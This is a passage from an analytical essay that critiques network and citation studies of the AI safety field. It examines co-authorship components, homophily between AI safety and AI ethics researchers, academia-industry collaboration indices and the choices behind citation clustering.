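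Real networks are less chain-like, but they also combine large components with very low density. Newman's largest network had about 1.5 million biomedical authors, 92.6% of them in one component. The average author had 18 collaborators, so about one possible tie in 84,000 was present. In most of his databases, the largest component held 80% to 90% of authors, so 95% is not unusual. Pepe and Rodriguez studied a research centre for sensor networks whose largest component grew from 51% of authors in 2001 to 96% in 2007. The 2,536 collaborations recorded by then could have covered at most 6% of the possible ties. The clustering coefficient fell from 0.65 to 0.33 over the same years.

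A rough calculation for AI safety gives a similar result. If each of the 200 papers had 12 authors, they would create at most 13,200 ties out of about 1.65 million possible, a density of 0.008. A few papers with a hundred authors would raise this considerably, since each adds 4,950 ties, but those ties are the weakest evidence of contact. Even at the lower density, the field would not resemble Zollman's ring, because an author would have about 15 co-authors on average, compared with two neighbours in the ring.

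The way the students found papers also favours a large component. Searching for a prominent researcher's work yields papers that are all connected because they share her as an author. A team that had never written with anyone prominent was less likely to get into the corpus, and more likely to form a separate component if it did.

### Central universities and insular labs

In the institutional map, 95.6% of institutions are in one connected component, and elite universities are the most central. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have more papers than any other institution but rank much lower in centrality. The students infer that the labs are more insular than universities and non-profits.

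Their measure is eigenvector centrality, which gives an institution a high score if it has strong ties to other institutions with high scores. The share of a lab's papers that have no outside authors would measure insularity more directly, and the two measures can disagree. Suppose a lab and four universities write one paper together, with one author each, and the lab writes another 99 papers by itself. If they have no other ties, all five institutions are equally central, although 99% of the lab's papers are internal. Another lab that wrote every paper with small non-profits that work with nobody else would have a centrality close to zero, although none of its papers would be internal.

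The labs' high output makes the students' interpretation plausible, because labs that mostly publish with their own staff would have many papers but few strong ties to central institutions. However, universities could also rank high because they often write papers with several other universities at once, which links all of them together. Counting the papers written only by a lab's own staff would settle the question for this corpus, though not for research the labs don't publish.

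The students also report an assortativity of 0.087 for the institutional network. The assortativity coefficient measures how far ties join nodes of the same type, in this case presumably the same sector, beyond what chance would produce. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines it as

r = (share of ties within types − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance).

*Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) explains that the numerator of r is modularity and the denominator is its maximum possible value. Random mixing gives an r of 0, and a network with no ties between types gives 1. For the earlier example of two triangles joined by one tie, r is (6/7 − 1/2)/(1/2) = 0.71.

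An r of 0.087 is small. If universities held 60% of the tie ends in the network, companies 25% and others 15%, then 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 44.5% of ties would fall within a sector by chance, and an r of 0.087 would raise that only to 49.3%. Newman calculates an r of 0.621 for race among sexual partners in a San Francisco study and 0.586 for American college football teams, which mostly play others in their own conference.

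The students read the low value of r as support for their view that collaboration across institutions holds AI safety together. However, r is calculated only from papers with authors at two or more institutions, so a lab could keep nearly all its work in-house without raising it. The coefficient shows that institutions pay little attention to sector when they choose outside partners, but not how often they choose them. Mixing can also be nearly random between sectors and far from random between fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports that over 80% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics.

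### The canon and the fellowships

Several readers objected that 200 papers was a narrow base. One noted that about 5,000 papers on Google Scholar cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which is in the corpus, and that even a strictly filtered set of these would differ greatly from the canon. Thieser, one of the students, replied that every purposive sample reflects the opinions of whoever selects it, and asked which people or institutions would balance this one. The students had considered quantitative criteria but worried that keywords would misrepresent such a fragmented field. They plan to repeat the analysis on a larger and less selective corpus.

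Another reader pointed out that much AI safety research comes out of non-profit fellowships that borrow mentors from other institutions, a problem that more papers alone wouldn't fix. The best known fellowship is MATS, which had roughly 20 times as many applicants as three years earlier, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The reader counted about 185 papers with contributions from MATS and estimated that adding the output of similar programmes would bring the corpus to 400 or 500 papers. The reader also suggested that the fellowships might explain why universities look so central.

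For example, a doctoral student might spend a summer on a fellowship, write a paper with a mentor from Anthropic, and give her university as her affiliation. The map then shows a collaboration between Anthropic and a university that had no part in the project, but omits the fellowship that introduced the authors. Such errors make universities look more central and labs less insular than they are. The students agreed that universities' centrality could be an artefact and said they would check how many of their authors were fellows or mentors.

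They had promised a follow-up with corrected maps, but Thieser had posted none by May 2026. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, apparently a later version of the work, was on the programme of a sociology conference in August 2026. Its abstract describes a purposive corpus of AI safety publications and again calls the field a trading zone, with researchers who have "hybrid credentials" connecting academia and companies. The abstract gives no new figures, so it is still unclear how much the original results depended on the choice of papers.

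Thieser also said the team wanted a comparison case, perhaps research on AI capabilities or another emerging technology with close ties to industry. Without one, it is hard to know whether the patterns are specific to AI safety or typical of any field where companies do much of the research.

### Academia and industry in AI at large

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) offers a partial comparison, based on about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal used a language model to label each preprint as academic, industrial, mixed or unknown. Because larger teams are more likely to include both sectors by chance, they divide the observed share of mixed papers by the share expected if authors teamed up at random. A value of 1 on this normalized collaboration index means as much mixing as chance would give, and lower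 values mean less.

If a fraction p of authors are academics and the rest work in industry, a random team of k people includes both with probability 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ. (The full formula also allows for authors of unknown type.) From the study's counts, p is about 0.72, so a random team of five would be mixed 81% of the time. If 20% of five-author papers are mixed, the index is 0.20/0.81 = 0.25.

Monthly values mostly lay between 0.23 and 0.37, with no lasting upward trend. The number of papers per month rose from about 1,000 to over 4,000, but the share of mixed papers generally stayed between 15% and 25%. Over a third of the 2025 papers had unknown affiliations, and Maganur and Kejriwal counted none of these as mixed in their main calculation. When they checked 50 unknown papers from each year by hand and reassigned the rest in the same proportions, they obtained values of roughly 0.33 to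 0.47.

They had to guess what share of a mixed paper's authors work in industry, and assumed half. If the true share were a fifth, p would be about 0.82 and the index in the example would rise from 0.25 to 0.32. So this assumption affects the index less than the unknown affiliations do, and neither brings it near 1.

A low index can arise without a barrier between academia and industry, because people in every field write mostly with colleagues at their own institution. Suppose half of all papers come from a single institution each, while the other half have authors drawn at random from everywhere. The index for academia and industry would be 0.5, but so would an index for institutions with names in the first and second halves of the alphabet. Isolating the effect of sector would require comparing collaborations between a university and a company with those between two universities or two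 companies.

The same example explains why the arXiv result does not conflict with the low assortativity, 0.087, that the Columbia students found. Half of the papers are each written within a single institution, so they create no ties between institutions. The other half mix at random, so assortativity would be about 0 even though the collaboration index was 0.5. The low assortativity therefore doesn't show that AI safety mixes the sectors better than AI research as a whole. That comparison would require calculating the same measure on both collections.

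The share of papers with both company and academic authors varies between collections. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) found that 1,919 (9%) of 20,549 papers at two leading AI conferences from 2010 to 2023 were mixed in this way. The share rose from about 2018, peaked around 2020 or 2021 and then declined. They counted every institution other than a company as academic, which would be a poor fit for AI safety because non-profits do a good deal of the research.

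### Ties from joint position papers

Some papers that link labs with universities are position papers, which argue for a view about risks or priorities and report no joint research. If 11 lab scientists and 11 academics sign one, it adds 231 co-authorship ties, 121 of them between the sectors. In an unweighted network, those 121 ties count the same as 121 separate projects, each by one lab scientist and one academic. Their total weight is 5.8 under Newman's rule and 26.4 under the students' rule.

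Newman doubted that co-authorship shows acquaintance when a paper has very many authors. A physics paper with 1,000 authors has 499,500 pairs of co-authors. Most of these pairs presumably don't know each other well, and some co-authors in such collaborations have never met. The signatories of a position paper may have had even less to do with one another if a few people wrote the text and the others only sent comments. But a scientist who agrees to sign has at least read the argument and probably knows one of the organisers.

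A position paper usually has no new results, so co-signing one is poor evidence that researchers see one another's experiments, including the failed ones, though it is better evidence that they agree about something. They may have come to agree by exchanging evidence, in which case the co-authorship ties reflect real exposure to one another's work, or the organisers may have invited people who already held the view.

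An analyst can test how much the results depend on position papers by removing them and measuring the network again. If the largest component still contains nearly everyone and the same people have high betweenness, the position papers hardly matter. If the academic and company clusters separate, they were connected largely by shared opinions, and the network would be a poor guide to who learns from whose experiments.

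## Co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics

AI ethics is the study of the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both want people to be able to understand and oversee AI systems, but relations between the fields are often tense. Critics of AI safety argue that its focus on future catastrophes takes money and attention away from harms that are already happening. Some engineers object that AI ethics recommendations are too vague to implement.

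*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, investigated whether researchers in the two fields also write their papers separately. The study appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026 and is the source of the earlier figure that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field. Roytburg and Miller conclude that there is a "schism" between safety and ethics, and that a few authors connect the two fields.

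In Zollman's model, sparse ties help agents who are testing rival answers to the same question. Safety and ethics researchers mostly ask different questions, so even a complete split between them would not by itself give AI safety transient diversity. The split would matter more for problems that both fields study, such as how to explain a model's decisions.

### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

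Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three cover ethics or secure and trustworthy machine learning. They left out preprints, partly because they thought finding the relevant ones would mean following links from paper to paper, which would distort the network.

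The first filter kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. (The counts for the individual conferences add up to only 11,746.) The safety list includes "reward hacking" but also "testing", and the ethics list includes both "racial bias" and "copyright". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then assessed from each title and abstract whether the paper was mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. That left 6,442 papers with 20,690 authors.

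In an appendix to the preprint version, Roytburg and Miller report testing both keyword filters on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated ones. The keywords found 90.7% of the safety papers but only 80% of the ethics papers. The rate of false matches was 41.3% for the safety list and 56% for the ethics list. The keywords may miss more papers in practice, because the safety and ethics papers in the test came from the same surveys as the keywords.

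The language model did better. Two people checked 120 of its decisions, and one disagreed with it on 11 and the other on 7. At those rates, roughly 700 to 1,100 of its 11,831 decisions were wrong. The appendix reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people, but that is 111/120, the share of decisions on which they agreed. Kappa should correct for agreement by chance. If each person had accepted half of the papers, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be (0.925 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.85, which is still high.

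The keywords also determine the labels. A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the number it matches from both lists. An abstract that matches "jailbreaking", "red teaming" and "hate speech" scores 2/3. The 2,874 papers that score 1 are labelled "pure" safety, the 2,959 that score 0 are labelled pure ethics, and the 609 (9.5%) in between are labelled mixed.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the keyword test. The unrelated test papers came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, so if 41% or more of them matched a keyword, a similar share of all NeurIPS papers should have passed the first filter, but only 13% did. If the false matches were instead mostly papers from the other field, most ethics papers would also match safety keywords, and far more than 9.5% of papers would be mixed.

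Authors get a score in the same way, based on all their papers. For the author network, Roytburg and Miller dropped everyone with a single paper, which left 4,564 people, or 22% of authors. This raised the share of mixed authors from 18.3% to 51.0%, so they outnumber pure safety authors (1,233) and pure ethics authors (1,003) combined. So much overlap makes it difficult to call this a schism, although one stray keyword in one abstract is enough to classify an author as mixed.

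### Shuffled labels and rewired ties

Roytburg and Miller used two null models to see which results could have arisen by chance. The first keeps every tie in place and reassigns the safety and ethics labels at random. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two triangles joined by one tie, one triangle consists of safety researchers and the other of ethicists. Homophily is 6/7 = 0.86. There are 20 ways to distribute three labels of each kind among six people, and their average homophily is 0.4. Only two of the 20, the original and its mirror image, reach 0.86. The p-value is the share of random versions with homophily at least as high as the real one, which here is 2/20 = 0.1. In a network of thousands of authors, 1,000 shuffles can detect much smaller departures from chance.

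The second null model keeps each author's label and number of ties but changes which authors are tied to each other. A program picks two ties, say A–B and C–D, replaces them with A–D and C–B, and repeats this many times. A paper with six authors creates 15 ties among those six people, and the rewiring scatters these ties across the network.

Rewiring therefore removes research teams as well as any divide between the fields. If a result differs sharply from its value in the rewired network but hardly at all from its value in the shuffled one, it probably arises because people write in teams, as they do in every co-authorship network. Only a difference from the shuffled network shows that the result depends on who works on safety and who works on ethics.

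### Ties inside each field

In the author network, homophily is 83.1%. Of the ties that involve a safety author, 73.5% lead to another safety author, and the corresponding figure for ethics is 68.2%. It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others, but a tie between the fields lowers both fields' figures and counts only once in the overall one. For every such tie there must be 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 ties inside safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 inside ethics. The overall share is then

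(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831,

exactly as reported. This leaves no room for ties to mixed authors. If those ties were part of the total, the overall figure would be lower, so the calculation must have left them out.

The 83.1% would then cover only ties between pure authors, who make up 49% of the network, which is a much weaker finding than "over 80% of collaborations". If mixed authors had as many ties as everyone else and formed them at random, only 0.49² = 24% of all ties would join two pure authors, and about 20% of all ties would join two pure authors from the same group.

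Under the labelling rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have a tie, because the keywords of any paper they wrote together would count towards both their scores and make at least one of them mixed. Homophily among pure authors should therefore be 100%, yet the three percentages imply that about 17% of ties cross between the fields. Perhaps Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to the field in which she had more keywords. The percentages would also be consistent in that case, and 83.1% would cover all ties, but half of the authors would not be "exclusively focused" on one field, although the article describes them that way. The code and data are public, so somebody could check.

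On either reading, about 50% of ties would fall within a field by chance. Among the pure authors, 55% are in safety and 45% in ethics, which gives an expected share of 0.551² + 0.449² = 0.505. The tie ends implied by the three percentages also divide 55 to 45. The separate figures for safety and ethics have lower baselines, about 38% and 29%, because each counts only ties that involve its field. All three values are far above chance. The assortativity coefficient would be (0.831 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505) = 0.66, slightly higher than the 0.621 that Newman calculated for race among sexual partners in San Francisco.

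A baseline of 50% is too low, because the same papers determine both the co-authorship ties and the authors' labels. Suppose every author writes three papers, each on safety or ethics with equal probability, and belongs to the side with more papers. Two authors share one paper, which happens to be on safety. Each is on the safety side unless both of her other papers are on ethics, so she is on that side with probability 3/4. The two are on the same side with probability 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.625. Homophily would therefore be 62.5% even if field had no effect on who writes with whom, while shuffling the authors' labels would give a baseline of 50%. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels.

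A shuffle also doesn't account for any other reason people work together. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2019) faced a similar problem in *Gender-Based Homophily in Collaborations Across a Heterogeneous Scholarly Landscape*, which studies whether researchers prefer co-authors of their own gender. Their method accounts for separate intellectual communities, because "not all authorships are exchangeable". Linguists mostly write with linguists, for example, so a discipline with many women will produce many ties between women even if nobody has a preference. Similarly, if ethics papers were more common at language conferences and safety papers at machine learning conferences, part of the 83.1% would reflect the separation between those disciplines. Shuffling labels only among authors who publish at the same conference would remove that part.

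The ethics side also has its own venues. Two ethics conferences supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers in the corpus (21%), but only 1.4% of all the papers Roytburg and Miller collected. Philosophers and lawyers who publish there may have no reason to write with people who publish at machine learning conferences, whatever they think of AI safety.

Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, tying two papers together if they share an author. Homophily in this network is 71.2%, but only 46.5% of the ties that involve a safety paper join two safety papers, compared with about 33% by chance. They attribute this to a small number of bridging authors. But anyone who wrote both a pure safety paper and a pure ethics paper is a mixed author, and mixed authors are the majority of people with two or more papers.

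### The authors between the fields

The claim that the link between safety and ethics is fragile rests mainly on an analysis of shortest paths. Roytburg and Miller ranked authors by number of ties and calculated what share of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors run through the top-ranked authors. The top 1% is about 46 people. They then removed the best-connected authors and recalculated the shares.

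| Share of safety-ethics shortest paths | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 5%, 100 authors removed | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Through the top 5%, 200 authors removed | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Forty-six people lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but they also lie on 52.9% of the shortest paths between groups chosen at random by shuffling the labels. The difference of about five percentage points is statistically significant but small, and for the top 5% of authors it is less than two points. The gap between the real network and the rewired one is much larger, which shows that co-authorship runs through well-connected people more than one would expect from the number of ties alone. This is probably because ties within teams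 are largely redundant as routes to the rest of the network, and the same would presumably be true among chemists.

The results of removing authors are no more worrying. Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity falls far faster than in the null models and that, after the removal of 100 authors, the paths through the top 1% "vanish entirely (0.0%)". The share of paths through the top 1% is also 0.0% in both null models, presumably because the 100 removed authors include the whole top 1%. The share for the top 5% falls no faster than in either null model. It drops by 37 percentage points when they remove 200 authors, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties. A falling share means only that fewer of the remaining paths run through the top authors, not that fewer paths remain.

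In both the preprint and the published version, the abstract states that "just 5% of papers" account for more than 85% of bridging connections. This appears to be a slip, because the only matching figure in the article is 88.1% for the top 5% of authors (228 people).

One result supports the idea that prolific authors matter for contact between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most ties, about 9% of the network, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, so the share of ties that cross between the fields fell from about 17% to 9%. But the change is gradual, as removing the first 100 authors only raises homophily to 85.8%. In the preprint's abstract, Roytburg and Miller called the effect of removing a small number of authors or papers dramatic, but they removed that sentence from the published abstract.

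Direct ties matter more than indirect paths for exposure to evidence, because agents in Zollman's model see only their neighbours' results.

### Distance between the fields

The last test measures how many pairs of authors can reach each other in a given number of steps, or hops. An appendix to the preprint gives the results for three distances.

| Pairs connected within | Safety pairs | Ethics pairs | Safety-ethics pairs |
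|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hops | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 hops | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 hops | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

The article emphasises that only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs connect within five hops, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. It doesn't mention that pairs of ethics authors connect even less often (15.0%). If the main barrier were between the fields, safety-ethics pairs should connect less often than both safety-safety and ethics-ethics pairs, but this happens only at three hops. At seven hops, the gap between safety-ethics pairs and the average of the two same-field groups is one percentage point and no longer significant.

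The low figure for ethics may have several causes, including the keyword filter, which missed 20% of ethics papers in the test but only 9% of safety papers. When the filter misses a paper, the co-authorship ties from that paper are left out too.

The comparison with 21.5% is also less telling than it looks. Shuffled labels can land on anyone who takes part in the shuffle, so the expected value is the average over all pairs of those people. For the pure authors, 30.4% of pairs are safety pairs, 20.1% are ethics pairs and 49.5% are safety-ethics pairs, which gives

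0.304 × 23.6% + 0.201 × 15.0% + 0.495 × 16.9% ≈ 18.6%.

The reported value is higher, which suggests that the shuffle also included mixed authors. Mixed authors probably have more papers and more ties than pure authors, so they are easier to reach. If the shuffle included only pure authors, the shortfall would be 1.7 points instead of 4.6.

Roytburg and Miller also calculated path lengths that treat frequent co-authors as closer. They describe the averages as "superficially similar", but paths between the fields tend to be somewhat longer. Overall, there is good evidence that safety and ethics researchers choose direct co-authors mostly from their own field, though comparing 83.1% with 50% overstates this tendency. The evidence that the two groups are far apart in the wider network is weak. The fields can still be divided in ways these distances don't measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026),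 in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that papers in the two fields rarely engage with each other's positions.

### One component or many

Even within AI safety, only 40% of pairs of authors connect within seven hops. By contrast, *What holds AI safety together*, the Columbia students' map of 200 canonical papers, places over 95% of authors in a single component, so at least 90% of pairs (0.95²) are connected by some path.

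The two figures differ partly because the 90% counts paths of any length, whereas the 40% counts only paths of up to seven hops. The latter share was still rising steeply at that limit, from 23.6% at five hops. Removing authors with only one paper does not explain the difference, because no shortest path runs through them.

Most of the difference probably comes from which papers are in each corpus. The 200 papers have 1,815 authors, about nine new names per paper, while the conference corpus has about three. Long author lists connect many people at once. The students also searched for the work of prominent researchers, which favoured a large component. Roytburg and Miller chose papers by their words, so a team that had never worked with anyone well known could enter the corpus as easily as any other. But they excluded preprints and company reports, which may be the papers that link such teams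 to the rest of the field.

The two corpora also reflect different definitions of "safety". The students looked for the field's canon, while Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "explainability" and "out-of-distribution", so their corpus probably includes many people who have never considered themselves AI safety researchers. *Whose Safety?* covers many of the same conferences but defines safety more narrowly. It counts work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, and places robustness and explanation for narrow or deployed models in a separate category.

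If, for example, half of the safety authors in the conference corpus met the narrower definition, only a quarter of safety pairs would consist of two authors who met it. The other pairs would include at least one person working on something like the reliability of image classifiers, and there is little reason to expect that person to be close to an alignment researcher. The 40% may therefore be a poor estimate of how well connected alignment researchers are. The conference data are public, so somebody could repeat the calculation using only papers that meet the narrower definition. If the share of connected pairs rose sharply, the broad definition would explain much of the contrast with the canon. If it stayed near 40%, alignment researchers who publish at conferences would seem to work in more separate teams than the canon suggests.

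## Citation clusters and what a citation records

Researchers read work by many more people than they coauthor with. Their reference lists record some of that reading, so a citation network can connect people who have never met. Analysts can build such a network in several ways, and the choice of method changes which papers are connected.

### Three networks from five papers

Suppose paper A (2017) introduces a way for an AI system to learn its goals from people's choices, and paper B (2018) describes a system that exploited a flaw in its reward. In 2020, two teams that don't know each other publish papers C and D, each citing both A and B. In 2022, paper E cites only D.

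Direct citation ties two papers if one cites the other. Here it produces five ties (C–A, C–B, D–A, D–B and E–D) and connects all five papers. Co-citation ties two papers if a later paper cites both. It ties only A and B, with a strength of 2 because C and D both cite the pair. Bibliographic coupling ties two papers if they cite the same earlier work, so it ties only C and D, also with a strength of 2. In each of the last two networks, three papers have no ties.

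Only the direct ties are evidence that one team read another's paper. C and D are coupled because their authors read the same work, although the teams had no contact. A and B are tied because later authors thought the two papers belonged together.

Both indirect methods are better suited to finding topics. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) uses coupling to find research areas, on the assumption that papers about related problems tend to cite the same prior work. *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026) recommends coupling for identifying research fronts and says direct citation puts more emphasis on intellectual lineage. Henry Small introduced co-citation in 1973. *Bibliometric Analysis of Scientific Publications on Blockchain Research and Applications* (2025) notes that analysts can change the scope of the groups by raising or lowering the co-citation threshold.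 If the threshold were three co-citations, A and B would not be linked.

Co-citation without a direct citation can indicate that two teams made a discovery independently. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) searched ICLR, a large machine learning conference, for pairs of papers from the same year that had no author in common and did not cite each other, but that later papers often cited together. Such pairs were about ten times rarer than in physics. The study suggests that preprints are the reason, because they turn parallel discoveries into chains of citations.

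A citation to a rival's recent preprint may be evidence of fast communication, but the team may have found the preprint after finishing its own experiments and added the citation just before submitting. The citation then makes independent work look as if the preprint influenced it.

### How an algorithm forms clusters

A map of a whole field has too many ties to sort by hand, so analysts use an algorithm to divide the papers into clusters with many citations inside them and few between them. A common choice, the Leiden algorithm, starts with each paper in its own cluster. It then moves papers one at a time into whichever neighbouring cluster most improves a quality score. When no move helps, it treats each cluster as a single node and repeats the process. The score is often a form of modularity with one extra number, the resolution γ:

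score = sum over all clusters of m_c/m − γ(d_c/2m)².

A higher γ penalises large clusters more. In the earlier example of two triangles joined by one tie, the best division at γ = 0.2 puts all six nodes in one cluster. At γ = 1, which is ordinary modularity, it separates the triangles. At γ = 3 it makes four clusters, and at γ = 4 every node is its own cluster. The ties are the same each time, so the number of clusters depends largely on the γ the analyst chooses. Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, uses an algorithm of this type in its *Citation Topics*, which divides the same literature into 10, 326 or 2,488 topics.

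Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) built the clusters used in the first detailed map of AI safety and described them in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*. They started with about 55 million articles and 1.4 billion direct citations from all of science. They tried 20 resolutions and kept the one that brought the average cluster closest to their target of several hundred articles, which gave 224,000 clusters. They then dissolved the roughly 97,000 clusters with fewer than 50 articles and moved each article to the cluster it had the most links with. After they added more articles, the final 126,915 clusters averaged about 830 articles each.

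The minimum cluster size is a problem for anyone looking for rival ideas. A school of thought with 40 papers that mostly cite one another might keep a neglected approach alive, but this procedure would merge it into a larger neighbouring cluster.

To test stability, Rahkovsky and colleagues ran the algorithm from ten random starting points and found that modularity hardly varied, with a mean of 0.183 and a standard deviation of 0.0018. But very different divisions can have the same modularity. For example, a ring of ten papers, each linked to the next, can be cut into stretches of three, three and four in ten ways, all with the same score. The similar scores therefore don't show that the runs grouped the same papers together. ETO, which maintains the current version of the map, acknowledges that different runs often assign the same document to different clusters.

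A second test used review articles, which usually cover one coherent topic. On average, only 24% of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review. Researchers evidently read a great deal outside their own cluster, so separate clusters on the map are not necessarily groups that ignore each other.

### Eight clusters and a ninth

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for AI safety research on this map. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University research centre that runs ETO. They focused on robustness (making systems that don't fail under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (understanding how systems work inside) and reward learning (having systems learn their goals from people).

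Toner and Acharya wrote a list of keywords, such as "adversarial example" and "human feedback". They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half of the papers were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters. Then they read random samples of titles and abstracts and dropped clusters in which less than 40% of papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

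| Area | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers in each cluster (main tables) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79% to 96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79% and 86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62% to 81% |
| AI risk and futures, listed separately | 1 | 1,268 | 41% |

The largest cluster had 4,406 papers, nearly all about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. The reward-learning clusters were mostly research on robots that learn from people. Toner and Acharya thought much of this work was done for reasons other than safety, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. The data predate most research on aligning large language models.

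The relevance figures for two reward-learning clusters are inconsistent. The main table gives 81% for one and 62% for the other, while the appendix gives 56% and 59%. The stated margin of error of ±10 percentage points could explain the second cluster's difference but not the first's. All four figures are above the 40% cut-off, so the selection of clusters doesn't change, but using the appendix figures lowers the estimated number of relevant reward-learning papers from about 2,900 to about 2,550.

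Toner and Acharya also found a ninth cluster, which they call a "grab bag" of research on AI futures, but left it out of the eight because fewer than half of its papers counted as AI papers. The cluster's most cited work is Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*, followed by *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out technical problems for AI researchers, and then Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

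The algorithm puts each paper in exactly one cluster, so separate clusters don't necessarily mean that people who wrote about AI risk in general had little to do with those who did the technical work. If 30% of the citation links of *Concrete Problems* led to the futures cluster, 25% each to robustness and reward learning, and 20% to interpretability, it would probably end up in the futures cluster even though 70% of its links led elsewhere. A research agenda that covers several areas could easily have links like these.

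Part of the separation also comes from how the clusters were selected. Toner and Acharya searched for three technical areas and required a majority of AI papers in each cluster, so a cluster full of philosophy and forecasting couldn't qualify, however often technical researchers cited it. Their hand screening removed technical work too. The last five clusters they dropped were all candidates for interpretability, and they estimated that these contained about 530 relevant papers.

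The number of citations between the ninth cluster and the other eight would be better evidence, but Toner and Acharya don't report it. Rahkovsky and colleagues measure the connection from one cluster to another as the share of the first cluster's external links that lead to the second. If the futures cluster had 4,000 external links and 400 led to the adversarial-examples cluster, the value would be 0.1. If the larger adversarial-examples cluster had 40,000 external links, the same 400 would give a value of only 0.01 in the other direction. The smaller cluster could therefore be closely connected to the larger one and still account for few of the larger one's citations to and from other clusters.

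Researchers also can't follow the clusters over time. CSET updated the map in August 2021, after Toner and Acharya had chosen their clusters but before they published, and the update replaced the original clusters. Toner and Acharya list the most similar new cluster for each original one, but a difference between the two could come from a change in the research or from the new clustering.

### The current map

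ETO's *Map of Science* now has over 91,000 clusters. The latest reclustering, in December 2025, combined citations with the similarity of titles and abstracts. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that clusters based only on citations sometimes included articles on very different subjects because one cited another. The new method is better for finding topics but worse for studying exposure, because two papers may now share a cluster if their abstracts use similar words, even if neither team has read the other's work.

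The map's AI safety filter selects clusters in which at least 10% of articles from the last five years count as safety research. ETO used an earlier version to identify notable safety clusters on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. ETO's newer *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* highlights the cluster "Security and Safety of Language Models", which has grown faster than 99.97% of all clusters.

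According to ETO, only articles more than 1,000 days old are used to form the clusters, and the algorithm adds newer articles to existing clusters afterwards. For the December 2025 version, the cut-off falls around March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. A line of safety research that began in 2024 therefore can't have its own cluster yet, even if its authors cite only one another.

### Citation studies from 2025 and 2026

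No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have mapped who cites whom within AI safety. The closest is *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), which compares research on reward models with research on evaluation metrics. Reward models and metrics both score an AI system's output, but a reward model's scores are used to train the system and a metric's scores to measure its quality.

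Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and checked the titles and abstracts of the papers they cite. This gave about 10,000 citations per field per year. A cited paper counted as reward-model research if its title or abstract contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy", and as metrics research if it contained "metric" or "metrics". Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other reward-model papers, while citations between the fields made up less than 10%.

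These words are a rough guide. "Policy" is a standard term throughout reinforcement learning, so the 40% probably includes many papers that aren't about reward models. The study also doesn't estimate what share of citations would cross between the fields by chance.

Gehrmann also tested whether the fields had missed anything useful in each other's work. The researchers who built a benchmark for reward models had concluded that its harder translation examples required more sophisticated methods, but they hadn't tried any translation metric. Gehrmann ran one from 2022 that was far smaller than the language models they had tested. It scored 86 on translations from English into Chinese, where the better of two large models scored 80, but it lost by 59 to 77 on translations from Chinese into English. At least one existing tool was competitive on part of the task, and the researchers had either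 not known about it or not thought of using it.

*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) covers language processing, machine learning and computer vision from 2015 to 2024. Each community cites itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as it would if authors chose papers at random from all three. If the communities were equal in size, 70% to 90% of citations would go to papers in the same community. But a vision researcher has good reasons to cite mostly vision papers, so the ratio doesn't show how much relevant work each community overlooks. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies are more insular and favor recent work more strongly.

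### What a citation says about reading

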